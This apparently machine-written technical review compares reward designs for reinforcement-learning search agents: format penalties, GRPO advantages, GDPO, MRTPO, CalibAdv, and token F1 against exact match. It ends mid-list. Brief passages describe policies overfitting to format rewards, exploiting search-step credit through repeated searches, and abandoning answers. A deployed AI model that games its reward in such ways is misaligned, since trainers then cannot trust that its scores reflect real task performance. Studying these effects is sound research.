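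| Reward rule | F1 of 0.8 | F1 of 0.4 | Each wrong answer | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed gets 0 | +1.75 | +0.50 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Malformed gets −1 | +1.27 | +0.60 | −0.07 | −1.74 |
| Malformed gets −2 | +0.99 | +0.58 | +0.17 | −1.90 |
| Floor of 0.1, malformed gets 0 | +1.78 | +0.41 | −0.62 | −0.96 |
| 0.9 F1 + 0.1, malformed gets 0 | +1.72 | +0.54 | −0.64 | −0.97 |

(These figures divide by the number of rollouts when computing the standard deviation. Some software divides by one less, which shrinks every advantage in a group of five by about 11% and changes no signs.)

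With a penalty of 2, the update makes the text of two wrong answers more likely. The best answer still has the largest advantage, so the policy doesn't come to prefer wrong answers over right ones. But the penalty also increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap in advantage between the best answer and a wrong one. The gap is 2.50 when the malformed rollout gets 0, 1.34 when it gets −1 and 0.83 when it gets −2. At −2, most of the update teaches the policy to avoid malformed output, and the signal separating good answers from bad is a third as strong as at 0. The floor narrows the gap only slightly, to 2.39.

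Wrong answers with an F1 of 0 get a positive advantage whenever the group's mean reward is negative. In this group, that happens once the penalty exceeds 1.2. If well-formed rollouts have a mean F1 of 0.3, a penalty of 2 has this effect when more than 13% of rollouts are malformed, and a penalty of 1 when more than 23% are. The problem should therefore be greatest early in training and on hard questions, and fade as the policy learns the format.

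This fits the training of Zheng and colleagues, who used GRPO. It fits that of Song and colleagues less well, because their main runs used Reinforce++ and their first stage should have made malformed output rarer before the penalty of 2 applied.

### When no answer is right

Now suppose that all four well-formed answers have an F1 of 0 and the fifth rollout is malformed, so only format distinguishes the rollouts. Under the hard gate, every reward is 0 and the group provides no learning signal. Under every other rule in the table above, each well-formed wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.50 and the malformed rollout gets −2.00.

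The size of the floor or penalty makes no difference here, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to it. A floor of 0.1 and a penalty of 2 produce identical updates. A trainer may pick a small floor so that format won't matter much. This works in groups with some good answers, but in groups without any, a small floor has the same effect as a large one.

These groups help if the policy can't yet produce the format, because they let it learn the format from questions that are too hard for it to answer. But the advantage applies to the whole rollout, including the wrong answer and the reasoning behind it. Once all five rollouts are well-formed, their rewards are equal again and the effect disappears.

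The hard gate has the opposite weakness, because it gives a wrong answer in good format the same negative advantage as garbled text. Wu and colleagues, who train with this gate, think such updates contribute to training collapse, in which a model's output degenerates into mixed letters and symbols and then endless repetition. They observed that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. They think the updates keep pushing the policy away from coherent text that ends in a wrong answer, with too few successes to counteract this.

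Their remedy, CalibAdv, scales up the positive advantages on the final answer until they balance the negative ones. It also reduces the penalty on search steps that retrieved useful documents. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 58 of 205. With CalibAdv it did not collapse, and its average F1 on seven test sets was 56.70 instead of 49.15. CalibAdv changes the advantages, not the reward, so the result doesn't show whether a floor would also prevent collapse.

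### Normalising each reward separately

Adding the two rewards before normalising them loses information. If correctness and format are each worth 1, a right answer in bad format and a wrong answer in good format both total 1, and GRPO gives them the same advantage.

*GDPO* (2026) introduces a method that avoids this, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

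S_i = (answer score_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation) + (format score_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

It then divides by the standard deviation of S over the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow as trainers add more rewards.

In the five-rollout example, the answer parts are +1.75, +0.50, −0.75, −0.75 and −0.75, as under the hard gate. The format part is +0.50 for each well-formed rollout and −2.00 for the malformed one. The totals are +2.25, +1.00, −0.25, −0.25 and −2.75, so the well-formed wrong answers stay slightly negative. Giving the malformed rollout a reward of −0.8 would produce the same result for this group, up to scale.

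That equivalent penalty changes from group to group because separate normalisation cancels the size of each reward, leaving a value that depends on how rare a failure is. A malformed rollout has a format part of −2.00 when one rollout in five is malformed and −3.87 when one in sixteen is. When no answer is right, the answer part is 0 and the format part again makes well-formed wrong answers more likely.

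Distinguishing two outcomes also doesn't guarantee that the better one gets the higher advantage. In a group with one right, well-formed answer, one right, malformed answer and three wrong, well-formed answers, GRPO on the plain sum gives the first an advantage of +2.00 and the others −0.50 each. GDPO normalisation gives the right but malformed answer −0.78 and each wrong answer −0.32, because malformed answers are rarer than wrong ones in this group. A trainer who cares more about correctness would have to give the answer score a larger weight.

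*GDPO* reports that its method converges better than GRPO on both the format and correctness rewards in a tool-calling task. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies the method to a search agent, using a weighted sum of the normalised rewards.

### Sending each reward to the relevant words

Even with separate normalisation, every word in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the policy outputs the right date but leaves out a reasoning tag, the format penalty applies equally to the date and to the place where the tag should be.

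Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, propose a method called MRTPO that divides the credit more finely. It uses the information that each scoring program relies on, such as a statement of the required format or a reference answer. After the policy has written a response, the software feeds the same response back through the model under two prompts. One prompt contains the information behind all the rewards, and the other leaves out the information behind one of them. Wherever the model's predictions for the next token differ between the two prompts, that token is relevant to the missing reward. (Tokens here are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, often shorter than a word.)

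The software measures the difference at each token t with the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If q_t is that distance and q̄ is its average over the response, the reward's advantage at token t is multiplied by

w_t = (1 − β) + β × q_t / q̄

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0, every token gets the same share, as in GDPO. The weights average 1, so the method moves credit around within a response without changing the total.

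In one example, a database query refers to a table called "telefone", which does not exist, while the reference query uses "phone". MRTPO places the penalties for failing to run and for returning the wrong result mainly on "telefone" and the selected columns, and the credit for good format on the tags. The method doesn't need a second model or require the policy to generate extra text, but the model has to process each response again, once for the full prompt and once for each reward.

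Zhai and colleagues compared the three methods on writing database queries (text-to-SQL), following instructions with many constraints, and calling software tools. The scores are average accuracies in percent.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL, 3B | 65.37 | 67.32 | 68.60 |
| Text-to-SQL, 7B | 70.93 | 71.55 | 73.15 |
| Instruction following, 4B | 61.12 | 61.37 | 62.54 |
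| Instruction following, 7B | 56.54 | 56.67 | 57.36 |
| Tool calling, 1.5B, non-live tests | 78.04 | 79.30 | 80.05 |
| Tool calling, 1.5B, live tests | 64.80 | 67.05 | 68.66 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, but some of the differences are very small. On instruction following, GDPO beats GRPO by 0.13 and 0.25 points, but the standard deviation of GDPO's scores between runs is 0.77. The clearest difference is on text-to-SQL with the 7-billion-parameter model, where MRTPO beats GDPO by 1.60 points and the standard deviations are below 0.3.

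None of these tasks is question answering scored by token overlap. The text-to-SQL rewards come closest because they combine a format check with two tests of the query, but each of the three is either 0 or 1. Token F1 gives partial credit for individual words, so MRTPO might behave differently with it.

### Does a format reward help?

All of this assumes that the reward should include a format term. The main argument for one is that a search agent has to write its query between the correct tags, or the software never runs the search. A policy that rarely gets the tags right will therefore find few answers, so a reward for answers alone gives it little to learn from.

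Jin and colleagues tested this by training search agents with and without their λ term. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, in both base versions, which have only learned to predict text, and instruct versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. They trained each with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. The training questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, and from HotpotQA. They tried λ at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the best value for each size, which was 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.2 for the others.

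The table shows exact match in percent, averaged over seven test sets.

| Starting model | PPO, answer only | PPO, with format | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| 3B instruct | 32.5 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7B base | 43.1 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| 7B instruct | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14B base | 47.9 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
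| 14B instruct | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

With a format reward, base models gained 4.0 points on average and instruct models gained 0.1. This supports Jin and colleagues' conclusion that the reward particularly helps base models, but their claim that it consistently improves performance is too strong, because the average fell in four of the twelve comparisons.

The smallest base model gained most on questions that need several facts. With PPO, its score rose from 8.8 to 32.3 on Bamboogle and from 27.3 to 38.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 40.6 to 42.8 on Natural Questions. Questions that need several facts often take more than one search, so the format reward may have helped by teaching the model to keep searching correctly.

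These numbers call for caution because the format reward was tried with four values of λ, which gave it more chances of a high score than the answer-only reward, which had a single version. The table also gives only one score per setting, so it doesn't show how much repeated runs vary. When a run collapsed, its score came from the last model saved before the collapse, so some of the gains could reflect runs that lasted longer. That might also explain the gap for the 7-billion-parameter base model, which scored 43.1 with PPO and only 35.0 with GRPO on the same answer-only reward.

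They also found that larger values of λ made the training reward converge faster. Some of this is automatic, since a policy that learns only the format already earns 0.8 when λ is 0.8. In tests with the 7-billion-parameter base model, a small λ had little effect and a very large one lowered the final score, which they attribute to overfitting to the format reward. This fits the table of rewards, where wrong answers in good format earn more than right answers in bad format once λ passes 0.5.

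Rewarding wrong answers for retrieval as well as format did not help either. Jin and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward of a wrong but correctly formatted rollout if its retrieved passages contained the reference answer. The average score fell by 1.0 to 4.9 points in three of four comparisons and rose by 0.3 in the fourth.

One argument against a format term is that the answer score already punishes the worst format errors. If the program can't find an answer, the score is 0, and if a badly tagged query never runs, the policy usually has to guess. A model that already follows the format has nothing more to learn from a separate reward, which is why Sun and colleagues left the format term out of *ZEROSEARCH*. The near-zero average gain for instruct models is consistent with this, and some researchers who score answers with a judge have also found format rewards unnecessary.

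Jin and colleagues show in their own answer-only runs that agents, including base models, can learn to search without a format term. They also cite Search-R1 and *DeepResearcher* as agents that learned from exact match alone, but *DeepResearcher*'s reward was F1 with a penalty of 1 for malformed output.

Some models seem to need more help. When Song and colleagues skipped their first training stage with a Llama model, it stopped searching and answered directly. That stage rewarded both searching and format, so it isn't clear which mattered. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that specialises in reasoning. It struggled to start searching, which they attributed to weak instruction-following, and it collapsed under GRPO, with an average score of 10.0. The general-purpose model they compared it with has the same scores as in the runs with a format reward, so the reasoning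 model presumably had that reward too, which would mean the format reward was not enough.

Jin and colleagues used exact match as the answer score in all their comparisons with and without a format term. F1 gives a policy more to learn from when its answers are rarely completely right, which could make a format term less useful or could reward well-formed guessing more. Jin and colleagues also used F1 and a format reward together to train agents that write long answers, but they don't report a baseline search agent trained on F1 alone.

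Trainers can also prevent some format errors without using a reward. In CalibAdv, the software inserts the opening reasoning tag at the start of the response and after each set of retrieved documents, so the policy can't leave it out. Wu and colleagues had noticed that good and bad rollouts both begin with this tag, so training kept raising and lowering its probability for reasons unrelated to the tag. Training no longer changes that probability because the policy doesn't generate the tag.

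## Partial credit against exact match: the controlled comparisons

Most direct comparisons favor token F1 over exact match as the reward, even when exact match is the test score, though F1 often gives some credit for wrong answers, which exact match never does. There are only a few such comparisons, and the size of F1's advantage is uncertain in all of them.

### Three rewards for one 7-billion-parameter model

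Song and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base once with each of three answer rewards: exact match, cover exact match and token F1. The table's first four numeric columns show cover exact match in percent, and the last shows average strict exact match.

| Training reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average, cover EM | Average, EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 | 36.3 |
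| Cover exact match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 | 50.5 |
| Token F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 | 53.0 |

The policy trained on exact match did worst, even when scored on exact match. Its cover exact match score averaged 20.9 points below the F1 policy's across the three datasets, but nearly all of this gap came from two of them. The gap was 34.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 24.8 on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, and 3.4 on HotpotQA.

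The result on 2WikiMultiHopQA is odd, because that dataset supplied 44% of the questions in the main training stage. The exact-match policy scored 29.0 for exact match there and 30.0 for F1, so its inexact answers shared almost no words with the references (an average F1 of about 0.01). On HotpotQA, the same policy's inexact answers had an average F1 of 0.32. This looks more like a breakdown on one kind of question than a general loss of accuracy. The policy may, for example, have left many of those questions unanswered. Each reward had only one run, so we can't know whether this would happen again.

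The rewards also had different ranges. Exact match and cover exact match gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, while F1 ran from 0 to 1. This difference alone has no effect if the algorithm subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. But if the runs kept the usual format penalty of 2, it equaled the difference between a right and a wrong answer under the binary rewards and was twice that difference under F1.

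This can't be the main reason exact match did badly, because cover exact match had the same range and came within 1.1 points of F1. Cover exact match doesn't give partial credit either, so its good result suggests that credit for right answers with a few extra words mattered most, and that credit for partly right answers added little.

### Nine runs of a 0.8-billion-parameter model

Jayadas and colleagues (September 2026) compared training runs that differed only in the answer reward and random variation. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO, using groups of five rollouts, on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that need two to four linked facts. The three rewards were exact match (as in Search-R1), token F1, and token F1 with the ReSearch format floor of 0.1.

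The model was trained three times with each reward, using the random seeds 42, 43 and 44. A seed is a number that fixes the order of the questions and the random choices in the rollouts, so the three runs with the same seed, one per reward, saw the questions in the same order. A checkpoint, or copy of the model, was saved every ten steps and tested on 51,713 questions from seven datasets, six of which were not used in training. The score is the unweighted average of the seven exact-match rates. The untrained model scored 0.092.

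The computing budget allowed 180 steps at seed 42, 230 at seed 43 and about 312 at seed 44, where the run covered one full pass through the training data. The matched-horizon comparison uses the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps of every run, so that longer runs have no advantage. A second comparison uses the best checkpoint within each seed's full length.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
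|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First 180 steps** | | | | |
| F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 alone | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| **Each seed's full length** | | | | |
| F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.315 |
| F1 alone | 0.313 | 0.291 | 0.352 | 0.318 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.318 | 0.294 |

All nine runs improved greatly on the untrained model, so the policy learned a good deal even with exact match as the reward. But at the matched horizon, exact match ranked last at every seed.

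The exact-match reward also came last on the other two measures. Average F1 was 0.340 for exact match, 0.393 for F1 alone and 0.389 for F1 with the floor. Cover exact match, which none of the rewards trained for directly, was 0.300, 0.370 and 0.353 in the same order. The policies trained on F1 alone more often gave answers that contained the reference along with other words (6.5%, against 2.9% for exact match), so a test that counts only exact matches somewhat understates their lead.

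The floor had no consistent effect on accuracy. It raised exact match by 0.9 points at seeds 42 and 43 and lowered it by 1.0 at seed 44.

### How firm the ranking is

If the reward made no difference, each of the three rewards would have a one-in-three chance of coming last at any seed. The chance that exact match would come last at all three seeds is 1/27, or 0.037. Jayadas and colleagues chose exact match as the reward to test before seeing the results, but they did not register a prediction that it would lose. Also counting the chance that it would come first at all three seeds gives 2/27, or 0.074. The chance that any one of the three rewards would come last at every seed is 3/27, or 0.111. Only the first figure is below the usual 0.05 threshold, and all three figures apply only to the first 180 steps.

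Each score in the table is also the best of about 18 to 31 checkpoints, which the researchers picked using the same test questions they report scores on. Scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, so picking the highest inflates every figure, perhaps by different amounts for different rewards. Training on F1 alone beat training on exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points across the three seeds. Jayadas and colleagues consider only the 6.9-point gap clearly larger than the possible inflation.

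That 6.9-point gap comes from seed 44, where exact match later recovered. Its best score in the first 180 steps was 0.249, but it reached 0.318 by step 310, slightly above F1 with the floor (0.309) though still below F1 alone (0.352). Exact match may therefore just take longer to improve, in which case a study that stops at 180 steps would exaggerate its weakness. No other seed ran long enough to check. Training with F1 alone was also uneven at seed 43, where the test score dropped sharply between steps 130 and 190.

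The plain average also gives Bamboogle's 125 questions as much weight as the 14,267 from PopQA, a dataset of questions about named people, places and works. Over each seed's full run, F1 alone led exact match by an average of 2.4 points. Bamboogle accounted for half of that lead, and without it the average lead would be 1.4 points. At seed 44, exact match scored higher than F1 alone on PopQA, where the answers are short names and requiring an exact match is less of a disadvantage.

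### Rollouts that never reach an answer

The rewards had a clearer effect on whether the policy reached a usable answer. Jayadas and colleagues examined 67,569 test rollouts per reward on the four datasets whose questions need several facts. The share that ended without a usable answer was 22.8% after training on exact match, 12.7% after training on F1 alone, and 5.0% after training on F1 with the floor.

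The policy trained with exact match did well when it finished. Among completed rollouts with two searches, the most successful number of searches under every reward, it answered correctly 38.6% of the time, against 37.8% for F1 alone and 34.1% for F1 with the floor. This comparison somewhat favors exact match, because the rollouts that policy failed to finish probably included many of the harder questions. Still, its lower score on these datasets seems to come mainly from not finishing.

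The same difference appeared during training, most clearly in the long runs at seed 44:

| At seed 44, from step 1 to step 310 | F1 alone | F1 with floor | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per rollout | 6.6 to 3.4 | 6.5 to 4.3 | 6.5 to 6.2 |
| Tokens per rollout | 6,435 to 3,694 | 6,360 to 4,730 | 6,380 to 6,031 |
| Rollouts cut off at the 8,192-token limit | 63% to 1% | 63% to 1% | 62% to 36% |
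| Rollouts with no valid answer | 72% to 1% | 72% to 1% | 72% to 37% |

At seeds 42 and 43, exact match ended with 9.7% and 14.1% of rollouts cut off, while every F1 run ended at about 1%.

Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the token limit acts as a hidden length penalty. A rollout that runs out of tokens scores 0. F1 often gives a wrong answer partial credit, so it rewards finishing even when the answer is uncertain. Exact match gives a wrong answer 0, the same as no answer.

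If this is right, rewards should fall as more rollouts hit the limit, and they should fall less under exact match. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.44 to −0.52 in the six F1 runs. For exact match it was −0.50, −0.38 and −0.20, so the expected difference is clear only at seed 44. The model may also have tended towards brief tool use before this training began, but the researchers did not test this.

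Shorter rollouts use less compute, but they didn't make the policy more accurate. In seven of the nine runs, checkpoints that searched more tended to score higher. The exact-match run at seed 44 reached its best test score at step 310, when more than a third of its training rollouts were still hitting the limit.

At seed 42, the floor increased the share of test questions with a valid answer from 89.3% to 98.2%. Few of the additional answers can have been exactly right, because exact match rose by only 0.9 points. The floor also increased the share of answer words that appeared in the retrieved passages from 83.0% to 88.5%.

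The floor also makes training look more successful than it is. In the first ten steps, all three rewards produced between 4.5% and 4.8% exact matches, but the average reward was 0.045 for exact match, 0.072 for F1 and 0.113 for F1 with the floor. At seed 44, the run with the floor had the highest peak training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%. The peaks were 0.314 and 21.9% for F1 alone, and 0.216 and 21.6% for exact match.

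### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

Jayadas and colleagues propose that exact match did worse because all the answers in a group too often received the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

If each of G rollouts independently has a probability p of success, the chance that all the rewards are equal is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

This formula appears in *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks they set themselves. It gives the following shares of groups with equal rewards.

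| Chance of success per rollout | 5 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 85% | 72% | 53% |
| 5% | 77% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |

In the Leiden runs, the rate of exact matches rose from under 5% to a peak of 20 to 22%. Even at the peak rate, about a third or more of the groups of five have rewards that are all equal.

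Jayadas and colleagues did not record how much rewards varied within groups, so they could not test the explanation directly. They did record the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pushes the model's weights to change, and it was lowest for exact match at every seed. They also tracked the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are. Entropy fell in five of the six F1 runs but ended near its starting value in two of the three exact-match runs. Within the first 180 steps, however, this difference appeared only at seed 42.

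Both findings are consistent with a weak learning signal, but other differences between the rewards could also have caused them. The records are evidence against another possible cause, unstable training under exact match, because the gradient norm stayed bounded and none of the nine runs diverged.

Wu and colleagues, who developed CalibAdv, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, also with groups of five rollouts, and used F1 as the answer score. Through most of training, 25 to 30% of groups had no rollout with an F1 of at least 0.7. Such groups can't contain an exact match, so under an exact-match reward at least a quarter of the groups would have provided no learning signal.

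*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure of exact match. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about past conversations using stored notes, with groups of four, the most that fit on one graphics card. Under exact match, the answer reward stayed at 0.0 for several hundred steps, and the policy could earn only the format bonus of up to 0.2. When they switched to token F1, the answer reward was 0.23 by step 5, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

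He and colleagues expect that groups of about 128 would contain enough exact matches to restore the signal, but their results make this doubtful. Even 300 steps with four rollouts each would mean 1,200 rollouts without an exact match, which suggests a success rate below about 0.25%. Even at a rate of 0.25%, only about 27% of groups of 128 would contain an exact match.

The policy's wordiness may have been a bigger problem than its accuracy. When asked which music service the user had been using, one model trained with F1 replied with a 14-word sentence naming Spotify. The judge gave that reply its top mark, but against the reference "Spotify" it scores 0 on exact match and 0.13 on F1.

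Switching to F1 allowed training to start, but the benefits were small. Training on the best of the three mixtures raised F1 from 0.119 to 0.131 on one test and from 0.141 to 0.155 on the other. The judge, which scored answers from 1 to 5, rated the trained model slightly lower than the untrained model on both tests (3.22 against 3.27, and 3.36 against 3.39).

### Larger groups instead of partial credit

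If the problem is that all of a question's rollouts receive the same reward, a trainer could keep exact match and generate more rollouts per question. Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge that this might have worked as well as F1 in their study. Extra rollouts help a good deal at a success rate of 5%, but the hardest questions need so many that the method takes a lot of compute. *Explorer-Zero* calculates that at a success rate of 1%, a trainer needs at least 299 rollouts per question to bring the share of questions with identical rewards below 5%.

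Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, tested both remedies on a different task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to operate everyday applications by writing code, and rewarded it only when the result passed every test. Their standard run used groups of 32 rollouts. Reducing the groups to eight lowered the share of tasks completed by 16.4 percentage points. Keeping groups of 32 but giving partial credit for the fraction of tests passed lowered it by 1.8 points.

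This shows that all-or-nothing rewards can work well with large groups. Partial credit may still help with small ones, since Pu and colleagues did not try it with groups of eight. Their smaller groups also gave the model a quarter as many rollouts to learn from, so some of the 16.4-point loss may come from less data. They ran each version only once.

When only one rollout in a group of n succeeds, its advantage is √(n − 1), and each failure has an advantage of −1/√(n − 1). With 32 rollouts, these values are +5.57 and −0.18. If the lone success was a lucky guess, the update strongly reinforces whatever the policy wrote before the guess.

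Partial credit also doesn't guarantee that rewards will differ between rollouts. In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with GRPO and a format penalty. The model improved at first, reaching an F1 of 0.430, but eventually all its outputs were malformed. Every rollout then scored −2, so all the advantages were zero and training could not recover. Dou prevented this by adding a reward for each step of reading evidence, based on how much the step raised the probability a frozen model assigned to the right answer.

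The reward-spread explanation also fits the results of Song and colleagues less well than those of Jayadas and colleagues. Song and colleagues used 16 rollouts per question, and their main algorithm, Reinforce++, normally compares each rollout with the whole batch rather than with its own group, so a question can affect the update even if every rollout fails. But they chose difficult questions. More than half of those in the main stage had taken another 7-billion-parameter model over 20 attempts to answer correctly, so exact matches were probably scarce across the batch.

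### Correct searches before a wrong answer

Under either answer score, GRPO gives every word in a rollout the same advantage. Suppose that in one rollout on the Hanover question, the model searches for the last king, correctly finds William IV, and then answers "26 June 1830", the date he came to the throne. If this is one of four wrong answers in a group of five, exact match gives it an advantage of −0.5. The update then makes both the wrong date and the successful search less likely.

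Wu and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each question, they collected the documents retrieved by the rollouts with the highest F1 in the group, provided that F1 was at least 0.7. They counted a search step as probably correct if every document it retrieved was in this collection. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 43.97% of the search steps with negative advantages were probably correct. The share was higher for early searches, because a rollout has more chances to go wrong after them.

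A step can retrieve these documents without being useful, so Wu and colleagues checked the measure on two samples of such steps. A large language model judged 83% of the first sample helpful, and the researchers judged 89% of the second helpful. The measure also misses some good searches, since the language model judged 17% of steps helpful even when none of their documents were in the collection. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so 44% is a reasonable estimate.

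CalibAdv multiplies a search step's negative advantage by 1 − c, where c is the share of the step's documents that are in the collection, so a step with c = 1 gets no penalty. To stop the policy from exploiting this with repeated searches, CalibAdv sets c to 0 when a step's reasoning or documents are too similar to those of an earlier step.

In tests on seven datasets, adding this rule raised average F1 from 52.63 to 56.25. Both versions also inserted the opening reasoning tag automatically. A cruder version of CalibAdv, which halved every negative advantage on search steps regardless of which documents were retrieved, scored 55.1, and the full method scored 56.7. Much of the gain may come from punishing failed rollouts less rather than from identifying the good searches in them.

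Wu and colleagues trained with F1, so partial credit doesn't solve this problem. It could even make the problem worse in groups where every answer is wrong. Exact match gives all the searches in such a group zero advantage. Under F1, a wrong answer that shares a word with the reference gets a positive advantage, and the others get negative ones even if their searches were better. If no rollout reaches an F1 of 0.7, CalibAdv can't correct this, because it has no documents from successful rollouts to compare with.

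### Where the comparisons disagree

Jayadas and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and He and colleagues all got better results from F1 than from exact match. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found the opposite with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports that a search agent trained on F1 alone collapsed, while one trained on several rewards did not.

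Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, since 7-billion-parameter models appear on both sides. The training algorithm doesn't fully explain it either. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* used PPO, which doesn't depend on reward differences within a group of rollouts, so exact match should hurt performance less. But Song and colleagues found a large advantage for F1 using Reinforce++, which doesn't normally depend on those differences either.

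The case for partial credit is strongest when groups have four or five rollouts and the policy rarely matches the reference exactly. With larger groups, the main evidence for it is the comparison by Song and colleagues, in which cover exact match did almost as well as F1. None of these studies varied the answer reward and the group size together, so they don't show whether a search agent needs partial credit or just more attempts at each question.

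## When the policy stops giving answers

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, token F1 did worse than exact match as a reward, which Xu, Lu and colleagues attribute to rollouts that end without an answer. They argue that F1 gives a missing answer and a wrong one the same reward of 0, so the policy has no reason to attempt an answer. Their data show that answers did disappear, but giving both cases the same reward can't be the whole cause.

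### Token F1 with and without penalties

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia, using PPO and questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each run lasted 600 steps. They compared exact match, token F1 and F1+ as rewards. F1+ subtracts 0.1 from the F1 score if the policy never searches and another 0.1 if it never answers. The table gives average scores on seven test sets.

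| Model | Training reward | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| 7B | Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| 7B | F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 |
| 3B | F1 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| 3B | Exact match | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| 3B | F1+ | 0.321 | 0.400 |

F1+ scored highest at both model sizes and on both measures. At 7 billion parameters, it leads the exact-match reward by only 0.007 when exact match is also the test score, and it trails on two of the seven datasets. The gap between plain F1 and exact match is also small for the 3-billion-parameter model.

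Over the first 250 steps, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained on F1 wrote slightly longer answers than the one trained on exact match, averaging 2.85 words against 2.42. Xu and colleagues say the longer answers hurt the final scores, but they don't show a link. A link is doubtful because F1+ still beat exact match, even though its penalties do nothing to shorten answers.

They then combined F1+ with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, and called the result Search-R1++. It scored 0.442 with the larger model and 0.331 with the smaller one. Most of the improvement seems to come from REINFORCE, which had already reached 0.437 and 0.328 with a plain exact-match reward.

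### Fewer answers, but no less accurate

To find out why the F1 runs were unstable, Xu and colleagues split the overall accuracy into two factors:

overall accuracy = answer rate × accuracy on answered questions

Suppose a policy answers 90% of questions and gets half of those right, for an overall accuracy of 45%. A drop to 20% could mean that it answers just as often but gets more wrong, or that it answers only 40% of questions and still gets half of those right. In the F1 runs, at both model sizes, the answer rate fell sharply whenever the overall score did, while accuracy on answered questions stayed fairly stable.

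Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance and describe the policy as minimizing risk. The stable accuracy doesn't fit that description very well, because a policy that withheld only its doubtful answers should have become more accurate on the rest. The policy seems to have dropped good and bad answers alike.

The test scores probably don't show the full effect of the collapse. A policy that had nearly stopped answering could not score 0.391, so that figure presumably comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse or after a recovery.

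### Why equal zeros are not enough

When a wrong answer and no answer both earn 0, the policy has no incentive to choose one over the other on a question it can't answer correctly. F1 gives some wrong answers partial credit, so it favors answering at least as strongly as exact match does. If equal rewards of 0 were enough to cause the collapse, the exact-match runs should have collapsed too.

Other experiments also count against the explanation. In the F1-only runs of Jayadas and colleagues, missing answers scored 0 as well, but they became rarer during training. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an explicit refusal. The agent refused only 1.7% of test questions.

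Training with exact match can also be unstable. When Xu and colleagues used a prompt that required written reasoning after every search result, the policy repeated reasoning tags and stopped answering. Removing that requirement from the prompt prevented the collapse, even with the same reward.

### Other possible causes

The drops in the F1 runs may be due to chance. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) describes ten independent training runs of Search-R1, the exact-match agent that Xu and colleagues built on. Performance fell to near zero and stayed there in one run by step 200 and in nine by step 1,000. A single stable run of 600 steps is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe. Still, Xu and colleagues saw the drops in the F1 runs at both sizes and in none of the other four runs. If two of the six runs were going to collapse regardless of the reward, the chance that both would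 be F1 runs is 1 in 15, assuming one run per setting.

The policy may also have reached the length limit before answering. Xu and colleagues allowed 500 tokens per response, so if the policy began to write more before its answer, some responses would be cut off before they reached it.

PPO itself is another possible cause, because it depends on a second network's estimate of the expected reward, and errors in that estimate could discourage answering. Jayadas and colleagues used GRPO, which has no such network. But GRPO was the least stable of the three algorithms that Xu and colleagues tried with exact match, so removing the network doesn't guarantee stability.

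*CriticSearch* (2025) attributes collapse to poor credit assignment for individual searches. A useless search in a successful rollout gets the full reward, which pushes the policy further and further from its starting model. Wu and colleagues, who developed CalibAdv, list numerical instability and rollouts unlike the text the model normally produces as two more explanations from earlier work.

Several measurements could separate these causes:

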